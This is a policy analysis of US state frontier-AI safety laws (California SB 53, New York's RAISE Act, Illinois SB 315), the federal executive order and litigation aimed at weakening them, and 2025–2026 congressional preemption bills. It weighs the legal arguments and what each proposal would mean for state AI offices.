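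The lack of agreed methods is harder to fix by 2028. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it remains "notoriously difficult" to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Illinois partly avoids this difficulty because its auditors mainly have to check whether a company did what it said it would. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the long lead time gives auditors time to prepare and that the law will create demand for them. It suggests that the emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. Without guidance, auditors chosen by the companies will probably set the standard in the first few audits.

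Other governments are considering stricter control over auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organizations, and a draft bill in Congress would have the federal government license them, according to DLA Piper. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists continuous assurance as one of its principles, but a developer in Illinois could release several models between yearly audits.

### Consistency and safety

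An audit against a company's own framework shows only whether the company followed it. If the framework sets the threshold for dangerous biological help so high that no model would ever reach it, an auditor can still confirm that the company applied the threshold correctly every time. Akerman, a law firm, loosely compares the Illinois law to federal securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. The comparison is limited because outsiders have no common measure for comparing the safety of two AI models the way investors can compare two companies' profits.

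The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights accepts that the audit is modest and defends it for that reason. Experts don't agree on safety benchmarks, so an auditor told to decide whether a model is safe would have no accepted standard to apply. But an auditor can already check whether a company kept a specific promise. This check is also useful to a state office, which would otherwise have only the company's word that it followed its framework.

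This defense works only when the promises are specific. The center complains that several developers publish commitments too vague to audit, such as a statement that the company "may also solicit external expert input". The Illinois audit could make this worse by giving companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises to finish its tests before every release risks a public finding and a penalty if it is two days late. It could avoid almost all of that risk by promising to test "as appropriate" instead. The duty to publish and justify any material change within 30 days may discourage companies from weakening their commitments, but it does not affect a company whose framework was vague from the start.

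The review of internal controls offers some protection, because an auditor can report that nobody at a company with a vague framework has the authority to delay a release, whatever the framework promises. Fuller protection would require rules that companies don't write for themselves. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. The baseline safety standards that California's Government Operations Agency recommended in November could serve as these rules, but California would have to adopt them and then add the outside audit that it dropped in 2025.

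## How the executive branch tries to stop state AI laws

The audits in Illinois and the reports to New York and California depend on state AI laws, which the Trump administration has tried to weaken since December 2025. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and federal officials can override one only with power that the Constitution or Congress has given them. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, agencies "do not themselves create preemptive force absent a statutory foundation".

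Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on December 11, 2025. It instructs officials to sue states, list burdensome state laws, withhold grants and look for existing federal powers that could override state rules. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) describes California as the hardest hit, because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

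*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) compares the signed order with a draft that leaked in November. The draft criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed concern about catastrophic risk as "purely speculative". The signed version names only a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Bullock, who writes for the legal research group LawAI, thought the change made an attack on SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain".

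### The AI Litigation Task Force

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department created it on January 9, 2026, a day early. In a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom found that no other agency had met its deadline.

The department needs no new authority to bring such cases, but it has to win them to block a state law. Under the order, the task force must pick laws that conflict with the president's policy of minimal regulation. A judge will consider only whether a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law, so a state law can conflict with the president's policy and still be legal. WLF points out that each lawsuit deals with only one law, and that the department faces greater difficulties when it sues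 without a company as plaintiff.

### The Commerce Department's list

The Secretary of Commerce had until March 11, 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws that identified the "onerous" ones. The list has no legal force of its own, but under other parts of the order, the task force can draw targets from it and states on it could lose federal money.

According to *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy Send Letter*, from Evans' office, the two members of Congress asked Commerce to include several state laws in its evaluation and complained that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. Commerce had still not published the evaluation as of June 22, more than three months after the deadline.

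### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thinks the threat to grants is the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. The main target is the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend fast internet service. After the administration restructured the program in 2025, about $21 billion was left over beyond what the planned networks would cost to build. The order told Commerce to issue a notice by March 11 making states with listed AI laws ineligible for this "non-deployment" money, as far as federal law allows.

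The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the program, missed that date too. Its head said the agency needed more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On June 30 she promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

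A notice came on September 3, but it dealt with homes and businesses that still lacked service. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reports that NTIA will address other uses of the money only once it knows what the extra round for those locations will cost. The round could take up to 97 days to settle which locations qualify, 90 for bidding and 90 for federal approval, ending in early June 2027. One outside estimate puts its cost at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, so roughly $12 billion to $15 billion might remain for the AI condition to affect.

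The condition is legally weak but hard to challenge in court. Congress divided the money among the states by formula and did not authorize NTIA to withhold it over unrelated policies. The order's stated connection is that differing state AI laws threaten broadband deployment, a claim Bullock finds hard to take seriously. But the broadband statute exempts NTIA's decisions from the usual law on agency procedure. In suits under that statute, courts can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. To avoid that limit, states would have to argue that NTIA exceeded its powers or that the condition is unconstitutional.

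A ruling in a similar dispute favors the states. The Department of Transportation had required states to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island held that this requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions. States probably could not make the arbitrariness argument in a broadband case.

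The order also requires every agency to review its discretionary grants, with no deadline, and to consider making a state sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law for as long as the grant lasts. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Whether an agency can attach such a condition depends on the statute behind each grant. In California, only the attorney general can enforce SB 53, and he is elected separately from the governor, so a state department that wanted a research grant might have no power to promise that he would not sue.

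### The two commissions

On paper, the clearest threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The order tells the FCC's chairman to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. He must begin within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so the delay at Commerce also postponed the FCC's deadline.

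The FCC would also struggle to find the authority to override state AI laws. The Communications Act lets it regulate telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one. Recent Supreme Court decisions have made judges less willing to let agencies find large new powers in old statutes. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, who firmly supports preemption but considered the FCC "highly unlikely" to succeed.

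The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had until March 11 to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The administration argues that a law against algorithmic discrimination could force a model to give false answers, which would deceive consumers. Bullock replies that Colorado's law covered only discrimination that was already unlawful, and that a policy statement cannot preempt anything by itself. The administration's argument hardly applies to the frontier laws, because they don't regulate what a model tells its users. They penalize companies for false statements about catastrophic risk, which is close to what the FTC's own statute does.

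The FTC had issued no statement by June 22. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a federal proposal that named Colorado's law, which the state had already repealed. The proposal resembles the assignment that the order gave the FTC.

| Tool | Due | Last reported status in 2026 | Main legal weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April | Must prove each law unlawful |
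| Commerce list | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22 | No legal force of its own |
| Broadband condition | March 11, 2026 | States still waiting for guidance on September 30 | Congress did not tie the money to AI laws |
| Other grants | None | No sign in mid-June that agencies had withheld money | Depends on each grant's statute |
| FCC disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Waiting for the list on June 22 | FCC's statute covers telecommunications |
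| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22; related proposal in July | A policy statement cannot preempt |

### Three arguments against SB 53 and the RAISE Act

**Conflict with federal law.** A challenger would struggle to find a federal law that conflicts with SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress has set no rules for frontier models, and the federal testing scheme of June 2026 is voluntary, so a company can take part in it and still publish a safety framework. A conflict could arise if a state demanded classified test results, but SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect national security or comply with other laws. Bullock doubts that claims of conflict will succeed against many state laws unless the federal government adopts significant AI regulations.

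**Undue burden on interstate commerce.** The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a memo for an industry group, explains that courts also read this clause as limiting states when Congress has not acted. Courts are most suspicious of laws that favor local businesses. If anything, SB 53 disfavors them, since several of the largest developers are based in California.

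Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, identifies *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970) as the main test for state laws that treat local and outside companies alike. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, relies on this reasoning. The firm's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* argues that a recent Supreme Court ruling narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine but left it "far from dormant". According to Bullock, the firm contends that proposals such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to deliver the safety benefits they promise.

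In that ruling, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most affected farms were in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that weighing such costs and benefits usually belongs to voters and their representatives. New York can therefore answer that its legislature has already made the judgment the firm disputes. In *Pike*, the Court also distinguished the packing rule from local safety laws, which courts have long accepted.

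R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* replies that AI is much more closely tied to interstate commerce and speech than pork is. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* also objects that a state may be regulating conduct beyond its borders. In practice, a company that publishes a framework for California publishes it for everyone. But the pork law forced farmers elsewhere to rebuild their barns, while SB 53 mostly requires documents that the largest developers already produced. New York's act applies only to models with some connection to the state.

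The complaint about a patchwork of 50 regimes is weaker against the three frontier laws than against other AI laws, because the three share most of their text. A challenger would do better to focus on what each state added. New York's registration fees and Illinois's yearly audit impose costs that California's law does not, though the amounts are small for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

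**Forced disclosure.** The First Amendment also limits a government's power to make companies speak, and the order asks Commerce to look for state laws that violate this limit by forcing disclosure. Courts usually accept laws that require plain facts about a product, but they are stricter when a law makes a company express a view on a disputed subject.

California lost two cases of this kind in 2024 before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the judges blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle material such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, they blocked a requirement that online businesses assess and report the risks their services posed to children. These precedents make the argument against forced disclosure a more serious threat to SB 53 than the other two arguments.

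The requirement to report incidents would probably survive a legal challenge, because a report consists of a date and a short description of what happened. The safety framework requirement is more vulnerable because a company has to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, and experts disagree about how real some of those risks are. California could answer that a framework describes technical practices the company chooses for itself. The RAISE Act requires more detail, so it is open to the same objection, but the Ninth Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in New York. Even if a court struck down the framework requirement, the duty to report incidents might survive.

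### The lawsuit over Colorado's law

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, had little to do with catastrophic risk. It required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as mortgages, college admissions and hiring to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The law was unusually vulnerable because Governor Jared Polis had signed it with open misgivings and legislators had already postponed it to June 30, 2026. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, Polis also publicly supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation.

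Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI anti-discrimination law on April 9, 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) describes xAI's free speech claim that the law forced developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems. That claim would be hard to reuse against SB 53, which does not regulate a model's answers.

On April 24 the Justice Department joined the case, which Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called its first intervention against a state AI regulation. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent even unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while allowing discrimination meant to promote diversity. The executive order had suggested interstate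 commerce and preemption as grounds for such suits, but the department's announcement used neither. The equal protection argument does not obviously apply to a law about biological weapons and stolen model weights.

The same day, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the order protects companies from penalties for anything they do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, which it had not yet filed. WLF counts the order as the task force's first victory, although the state had asked for the pause too and the judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

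Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools materially influence important decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, notes that it drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) partly attributes the rewrite to federal pressure, but it is hard to tell how much that pressure mattered because the state had its own doubts about the law.

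The lawsuit can still delay the new law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing, and LawFuel says the pause also covers the new law. xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes writing the rules to request its injunction. If the state finished on December 15, 2026, xAI could wait until January 12. If the judge then ruled against xAI on March 12, Colorado could punish only violations after March 26, nearly three months after the law's January 1 start date.

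### Whether anyone has challenged the frontier laws

The federal intervention in Colorado is the only documented court action under the order. In December 2025, Bullock knew of no suit against the most prominent state AI laws, and noted that companies had every reason to sue if they had a good case. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no indication that the White House had challenged a state's AI law in court or withheld money. It apparently did not count Colorado. Neither account rules out a later challenge, and both came before Illinois enacted SB 315 in July.

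Companies have had little reason to sue so far, partly because their duties in New York and Illinois do not begin until 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and are unlikely to challenge it, while a small developer outside the $500 million class has few duties to challenge. The most likely challengers are a large developer that objects to disclosure, as xAI did in Colorado's case, or a trade association acting for several companies.

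### What threats achieve without a ruling

A state can't easily sue over a condition that the federal government has not yet imposed, so NTIA's delay leaves the threat in place without giving states a decision to challenge. The delay also hurts states that have no frontier AI law. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reports that on September 30, six senators from both parties, including Republicans from Maine and Louisiana, pressed for the overdue guidance.

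California has already had to choose between broadband money and a state law, though not one about AI. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state accepted $1.4 billion from the BEAD program in November. Consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse the money because they feared its conditions would effectively cancel California's net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favoring some traffic over other traffic. California said it still wanted to enforce the law. It could respond in the same way to a condition aimed at SB 53, but the pressure could be strong, since $1.4 billion is 500 times what California requested for all its SB 53 staff at Cal OES and the Department of Justice.

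Legal defense also takes up staff time. Colorado Attorney General Weiser's *Defending Colorado* page lists 80 lawsuits that his office had filed or joined against the Trump administration by September 2026, about four a month. Few concern AI, but the same office has to defend the AI law and write the rules for its replacement. Businesses were already objecting to the draft rules. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked for at least twelve months before companies had to comply. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

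There is little evidence that the order made legislators drop bills. The Associated Press found that legislators had moved from broad laws on AI bias to narrower ones, but it linked this to governors who had vetoed or derailed the earlier bills as too hard on industry. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the AP that state legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. New York rewrote the RAISE Act three months after Trump signed the order, but Hochul's bargaining with legislators and the industry's opposition had begun before the order.

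States also kept passing laws. Illinois enacted SB 315 almost unanimously, and its sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". In October, Connecticut began requiring employers to disclose whether AI contributed to mass layoffs, according to Mills. Even Colorado passed a second AI law in 2026, on chatbot safety.

Bullock expected the threat to work best in small conservative states whose large rural populations need the broadband money and whose governors would rather not fight the president. California, New York and Illinois are large, wealthy and run by Democrats, so their persistence is weak evidence of whether the threat has deterred legislators in poorer states from introducing bills.

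## What bills in Congress would do to state laws and offices

Congress can override state law by statute, which the president's order could only threaten to do. Members of Congress have proposed this several times since the spring of 2025. The first proposals included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. Later bills did, and the leading proposals as of December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in force.

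### The ten-year moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have broadly stopped states from enforcing limits on AI and automated decision-making, but spared laws that made AI easier to develop or use. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law, and the moratorium would have made SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely unenforceable from the start. It would not have set any federal safety rules.

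Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee tried to avoid this problem by making compliance with the moratorium a condition of BEAD broadband funding. The December 2025 executive order later used the same program as leverage.

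Negotiators shortened the moratorium to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates opposition to preemption itself, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, also voted for removal after the compromise collapsed.

In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They gave up in early December after members of both parties objected, and Trump signed his executive order days later.

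### The White House recommendations

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the recommendations called for preempting state laws that impose "undue burdens" and for avoiding "a fragmented patchwork of state regulations." Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reports that states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child protection, control their own use of AI, and decide where companies may build data centers.

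The White House also preferred relying on existing regulators to creating a new one for AI. That approach would work for AI in banking or medicine, which already have federal regulators. But no federal regulator had a mandate to check whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a biological weapon. If Congress had followed these recommendations and treated SB 53 as an undue burden, companies could have stopped reporting to California without having to report to anyone else.

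A Senate Republican proposal released the same day went a little further and would have created a Department of Energy program to study frontier risks, including loss of control.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people and businesses use AI.

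In return, the draft would have put much of the states' template into federal law. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to examine them every six months. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model would have counted as an incident even if nobody was hurt. However, the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft left out models that deceive their developers, which all three state laws cover.

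News reports disagreed about whether the draft would override the state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. But a document from Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized," and Roll Call found that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt all three.

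Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who wanted federal safety rules. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because of its sweeping preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft's provisions on frontier models and introduced them on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. The new bill would block state laws on fewer subjects than the draft, but with no expiry date. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting.

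The word "new" was ambiguous. It could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law, in which case SB 53 would survive, or any duties beyond those in the federal law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that welcomed the bill, said it would take precedence over new state laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. A court would probably give the summary some weight, though less than the text of the law.

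The federal rules would have been stronger than the states' in several ways. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state does. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days at first, and then through renewable 90-day orders. A loss of control would have to be reported within 72 hours even if it injured no one, so the bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack that fell outside SB 53.

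Much of the bill's wording came from the states. Its registration section requires the same ownership details as New York's but raises the fine from $1,000 to $10,000 a day. Its yearly audit closely follows Illinois's, including the company's right to forbid auditors from taking notes. Congress could therefore use the states' drafting without hiring anyone from a state office.

The narrower preemption won over some opponents. Public Knowledge, a consumer technology group, opposed preemption in the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

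### The bills of late 2026

In early October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, described a fear among Democrats that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November election and the start of the new Congress. One candidate was a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were reportedly negotiating, but they seemed far from agreement. Later that month, a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress became public.

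By early December three other bills had become the main proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce with power to block dangerous models.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new version.
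- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing, as in Trahan's bill.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three bills.

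Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not have to follow most of its rules until December 2028, almost a year after Illinois's audits begin. State offices would do much of the routine oversight until then.

The executive branch may move faster. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that Trump announced in October, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors, which is a year before Illinois requires them to.

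*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They would need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 11 more senators and up to 31 more representatives than they have. A federal floor therefore depends on Trump's signature or on many Republicans voting to override his veto. Republicans who want a ceiling would need Democratic leaders to let their bills come to a vote.

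### What each proposal would take from the states

The proposals differ in how they treat each part of a state's capacity. In the table, "fees" means the fees that fund an office such as New York's DIGIT.

| Proposal | Authority to make rules | Power to enforce | Incident reports | Fees and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Suspended for ten years, later five, for most AI laws | Suspended with those laws | No duty to report to states or Washington | No fees; states would have to pay staff themselves |
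| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Lost where a law imposes "undue burdens" | States keep general laws, such as those on fraud | No new federal regulator to receive them | Fees end if Congress overrides the law behind them |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Suspended for three years for laws on model development | State attorneys general may enforce the federal rules | Go to CAISI; state attorneys general may see them | Federal government collects audit licensing fees |
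| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lost for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no expiry date | State attorneys general may enforce the federal rules | Go to Commerce; state attorneys general may get copies | Federal government collects registration fees |
| Three bills of December 2026 | Kept for stronger laws | Kept for stronger laws | Duties under stronger state laws continue | Fees under stronger state laws continue |

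Under the June draft and the July bill, state attorneys general would gain a federal role, while specialized state offices would lose theirs. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) called the June arrangement "cooperative federalism" and argued that having several enforcers would keep the federal government from being "a single point of failure." Under the July bill, California's Department of Justice could ask for companies' incident reports, but Cal OES would have no right to them. New York's ASSET unit could get copies, but DIGIT could not. The bill would give states no money to analyze the reports.

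The July bill would also make a state attorney general's power to sue depend on the federal government. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue without waiting for anyone. Suppose California sues a developer in March for breaking its own safety framework, and the US attorney general sues over the same violation in May. Under the July bill, California's case would stop until the federal case ended. It could restart if a court dismissed the federal case without deciding it, but not if the federal government won a binding judgment, even one with a small penalty.

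The possible penalties would be larger, though, because each day of a violation would count separately. A company that went 30 days without a required framework could owe up to $30 million. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation and has no provision counting each day as a separate violation.

### What New York's office could still do

Suppose a federal law takes effect on July 1, 2027, six months after the RAISE Act does. As in the earlier fee example, four large developers have registered with DIGIT, an office that costs $4 million a year. Each has sent two quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, so the office has eight on file.

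If Congress set a ceiling on state requirements using the wording of the July FRONTIER Act, and courts read "new" broadly, DIGIT could no longer require incident reports, safety frameworks or risk summaries. The ceiling would also cover registration that a state makes a condition of developing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk, so New York would probably lose its register and the fee that pays for the office.

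DIGIT could keep the eight summaries and study what companies publish under federal law. It could also advise state agencies that buy AI systems, because the bill leaves procurement to the states. Its specialists could help ASSET if federal rules let the attorney general share reports with them. But legislators would have to find up to $4 million a year in the general budget or shrink the office.

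If Congress set minimum standards that states could exceed, New York's DIGIT office would keep its register, fees and reports, and could still write stricter rules. For example, if federal law required an incident report within 72 hours, New York could accept the same report and ask for more detail later. The office could also compare its confidential summaries with whatever the federal regulator publishes. Companies might complain about answering to two regulators, but they could use much of the same material for both.

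Under a three-year bar, from July 2027 to the end of June 2030, DIGIT would be in much the same position as under a ceiling. When the bar expired, New York could probably enforce the RAISE Act again without a new vote, because preemption suspends a state law without repealing it. But DIGIT would have missed twelve rounds of summaries from the four developers (48 documents), and its staff might have left.

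New York could keep two specialists through those three years for about $1.9 million, at the rate California requested for Cal OES. If it let everyone go and hiring took as long as it did the first time, the office would have no full-time employee until about April 2031.

Congress might extend the bar on state laws past its expiry date. In the June draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the federal audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. Legislators who wanted to keep the audits would be under pressure to renew the bar as part of the same deal. New York would have to decide in 2027 whether to pay two people to wait for the bar to expire, without knowing whether Congress would extend it.

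### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption most often argue that differing state laws are expensive to follow. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as a uniform standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. The three frontier laws are poor evidence for this argument because they share most of their wording. In July 2025, before any of the main state bills had become law, the Carnegie Endowment found important overlaps among them. CSIS sees a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks, in the states and abroad.

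The laws differ on deadlines, registration and audits, but a company can handle most of these differences by following the strictest rule. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it also meets California's 15-day deadline. It can write one framework detailed enough for New York and publish it everywhere.

Registration and audits cost more. In the earlier example, a developer paid New York up to $1 million if the office split its costs equally. An Illinois audit that took four specialists three months would require one person-year of work, which would cost about $350,000 at IFP's rate for federal testers. Even if the auditor charged three times that, the New York fee and the audit would together cost about $2 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, and 0.02 percent for one with $10 billion.

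One national rule would not save most of that money. The July FRONTIER Act had its own registration, fees and yearly audit, and it required the largest developers to pay for a second kind of assessment at least every six months. Companies would mainly have saved the cost of filing similar documents in several states.

The argument is more persuasive about laws that states have not yet passed. If twenty states set up registers with their own fees and forms, the paperwork would grow quickly. States could also adopt conflicting requirements, for example if one ordered companies to keep detailed records of dangerous test results and another ordered them to delete those records. But so far, legislators in New York and Illinois have mostly copied California.

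National security is a better reason for federal rules. Federal agencies can compare a company's tests with classified information, and they are responsible for stopping foreign spies from stealing a model's weights. Each state office that holds confidential reports is also another target for hackers. Qualified testers are scarce, so one well-staffed federal office could probably do more than several small ones. These are reasons for a federal duty to report and test, but not for a company to stop sending New York a short incident report, especially since companies can redact security details from the documents they publish.

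Supporters also object that a few states are making policy for the whole country. Ohio voters didn't elect the legislators who passed California's SB 53, but a developer's framework under that law applies to its models everywhere. This imposes little on Ohio as long as the state laws mostly require disclosure, and Ohio residents can read the same documents. The imposition would be much larger if California adopted the shutdown power that its Government Operations Agency recommended in November, because a California order could then stop Ohio businesses from using a model they relied on.

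### The case against overriding the states

Opponents answer that if a federal law were weak or badly run, nobody could correct it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call that the June draft turned the current floor into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake." State attorneys general have also warned of a ceiling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), although the June and July proposals would have given their offices new powers.

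The federal record gives this worry some support. The federal testing center lost two directors within four months in 2026, and the administration stopped it from publishing assessments of particular models. Had a ceiling applied, a new administration could have left federal rules largely unenforced, and states could not have replaced them with their own. State attorneys general could still have sued under the federal law, but only until the federal government brought its own case.

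Another objection is that preemption can block laws its sponsors did not mean to block. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from use. If a state required chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, for example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply. Under the June draft, a court would have had to decide whether that law regulated the model's development or its use. In a letter about preemption, the California Attorney General cites chatbots and deepfakes among the harms the state has tried to prevent. The July bill reduced this problem by naming the subjects it covered and expressly protecting laws about children.

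When the June draft came out, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI proposed that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts." This is a useful test. The 2025 moratorium fails it because it offered no protections. The July FRONTIER Act comes much closer. It would have limited state rules about disclosure, incident reports and audits, but given the federal government the power to stop a dangerous model, which none of the three states has. Whether that was a good trade depends largely on whether the Commerce Department would have used its new powers. The December bills avoid the trade by letting states keep their stronger laws, which would still apply if the department did not act.

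## Earlier cases of state policy and staff moving to Washington

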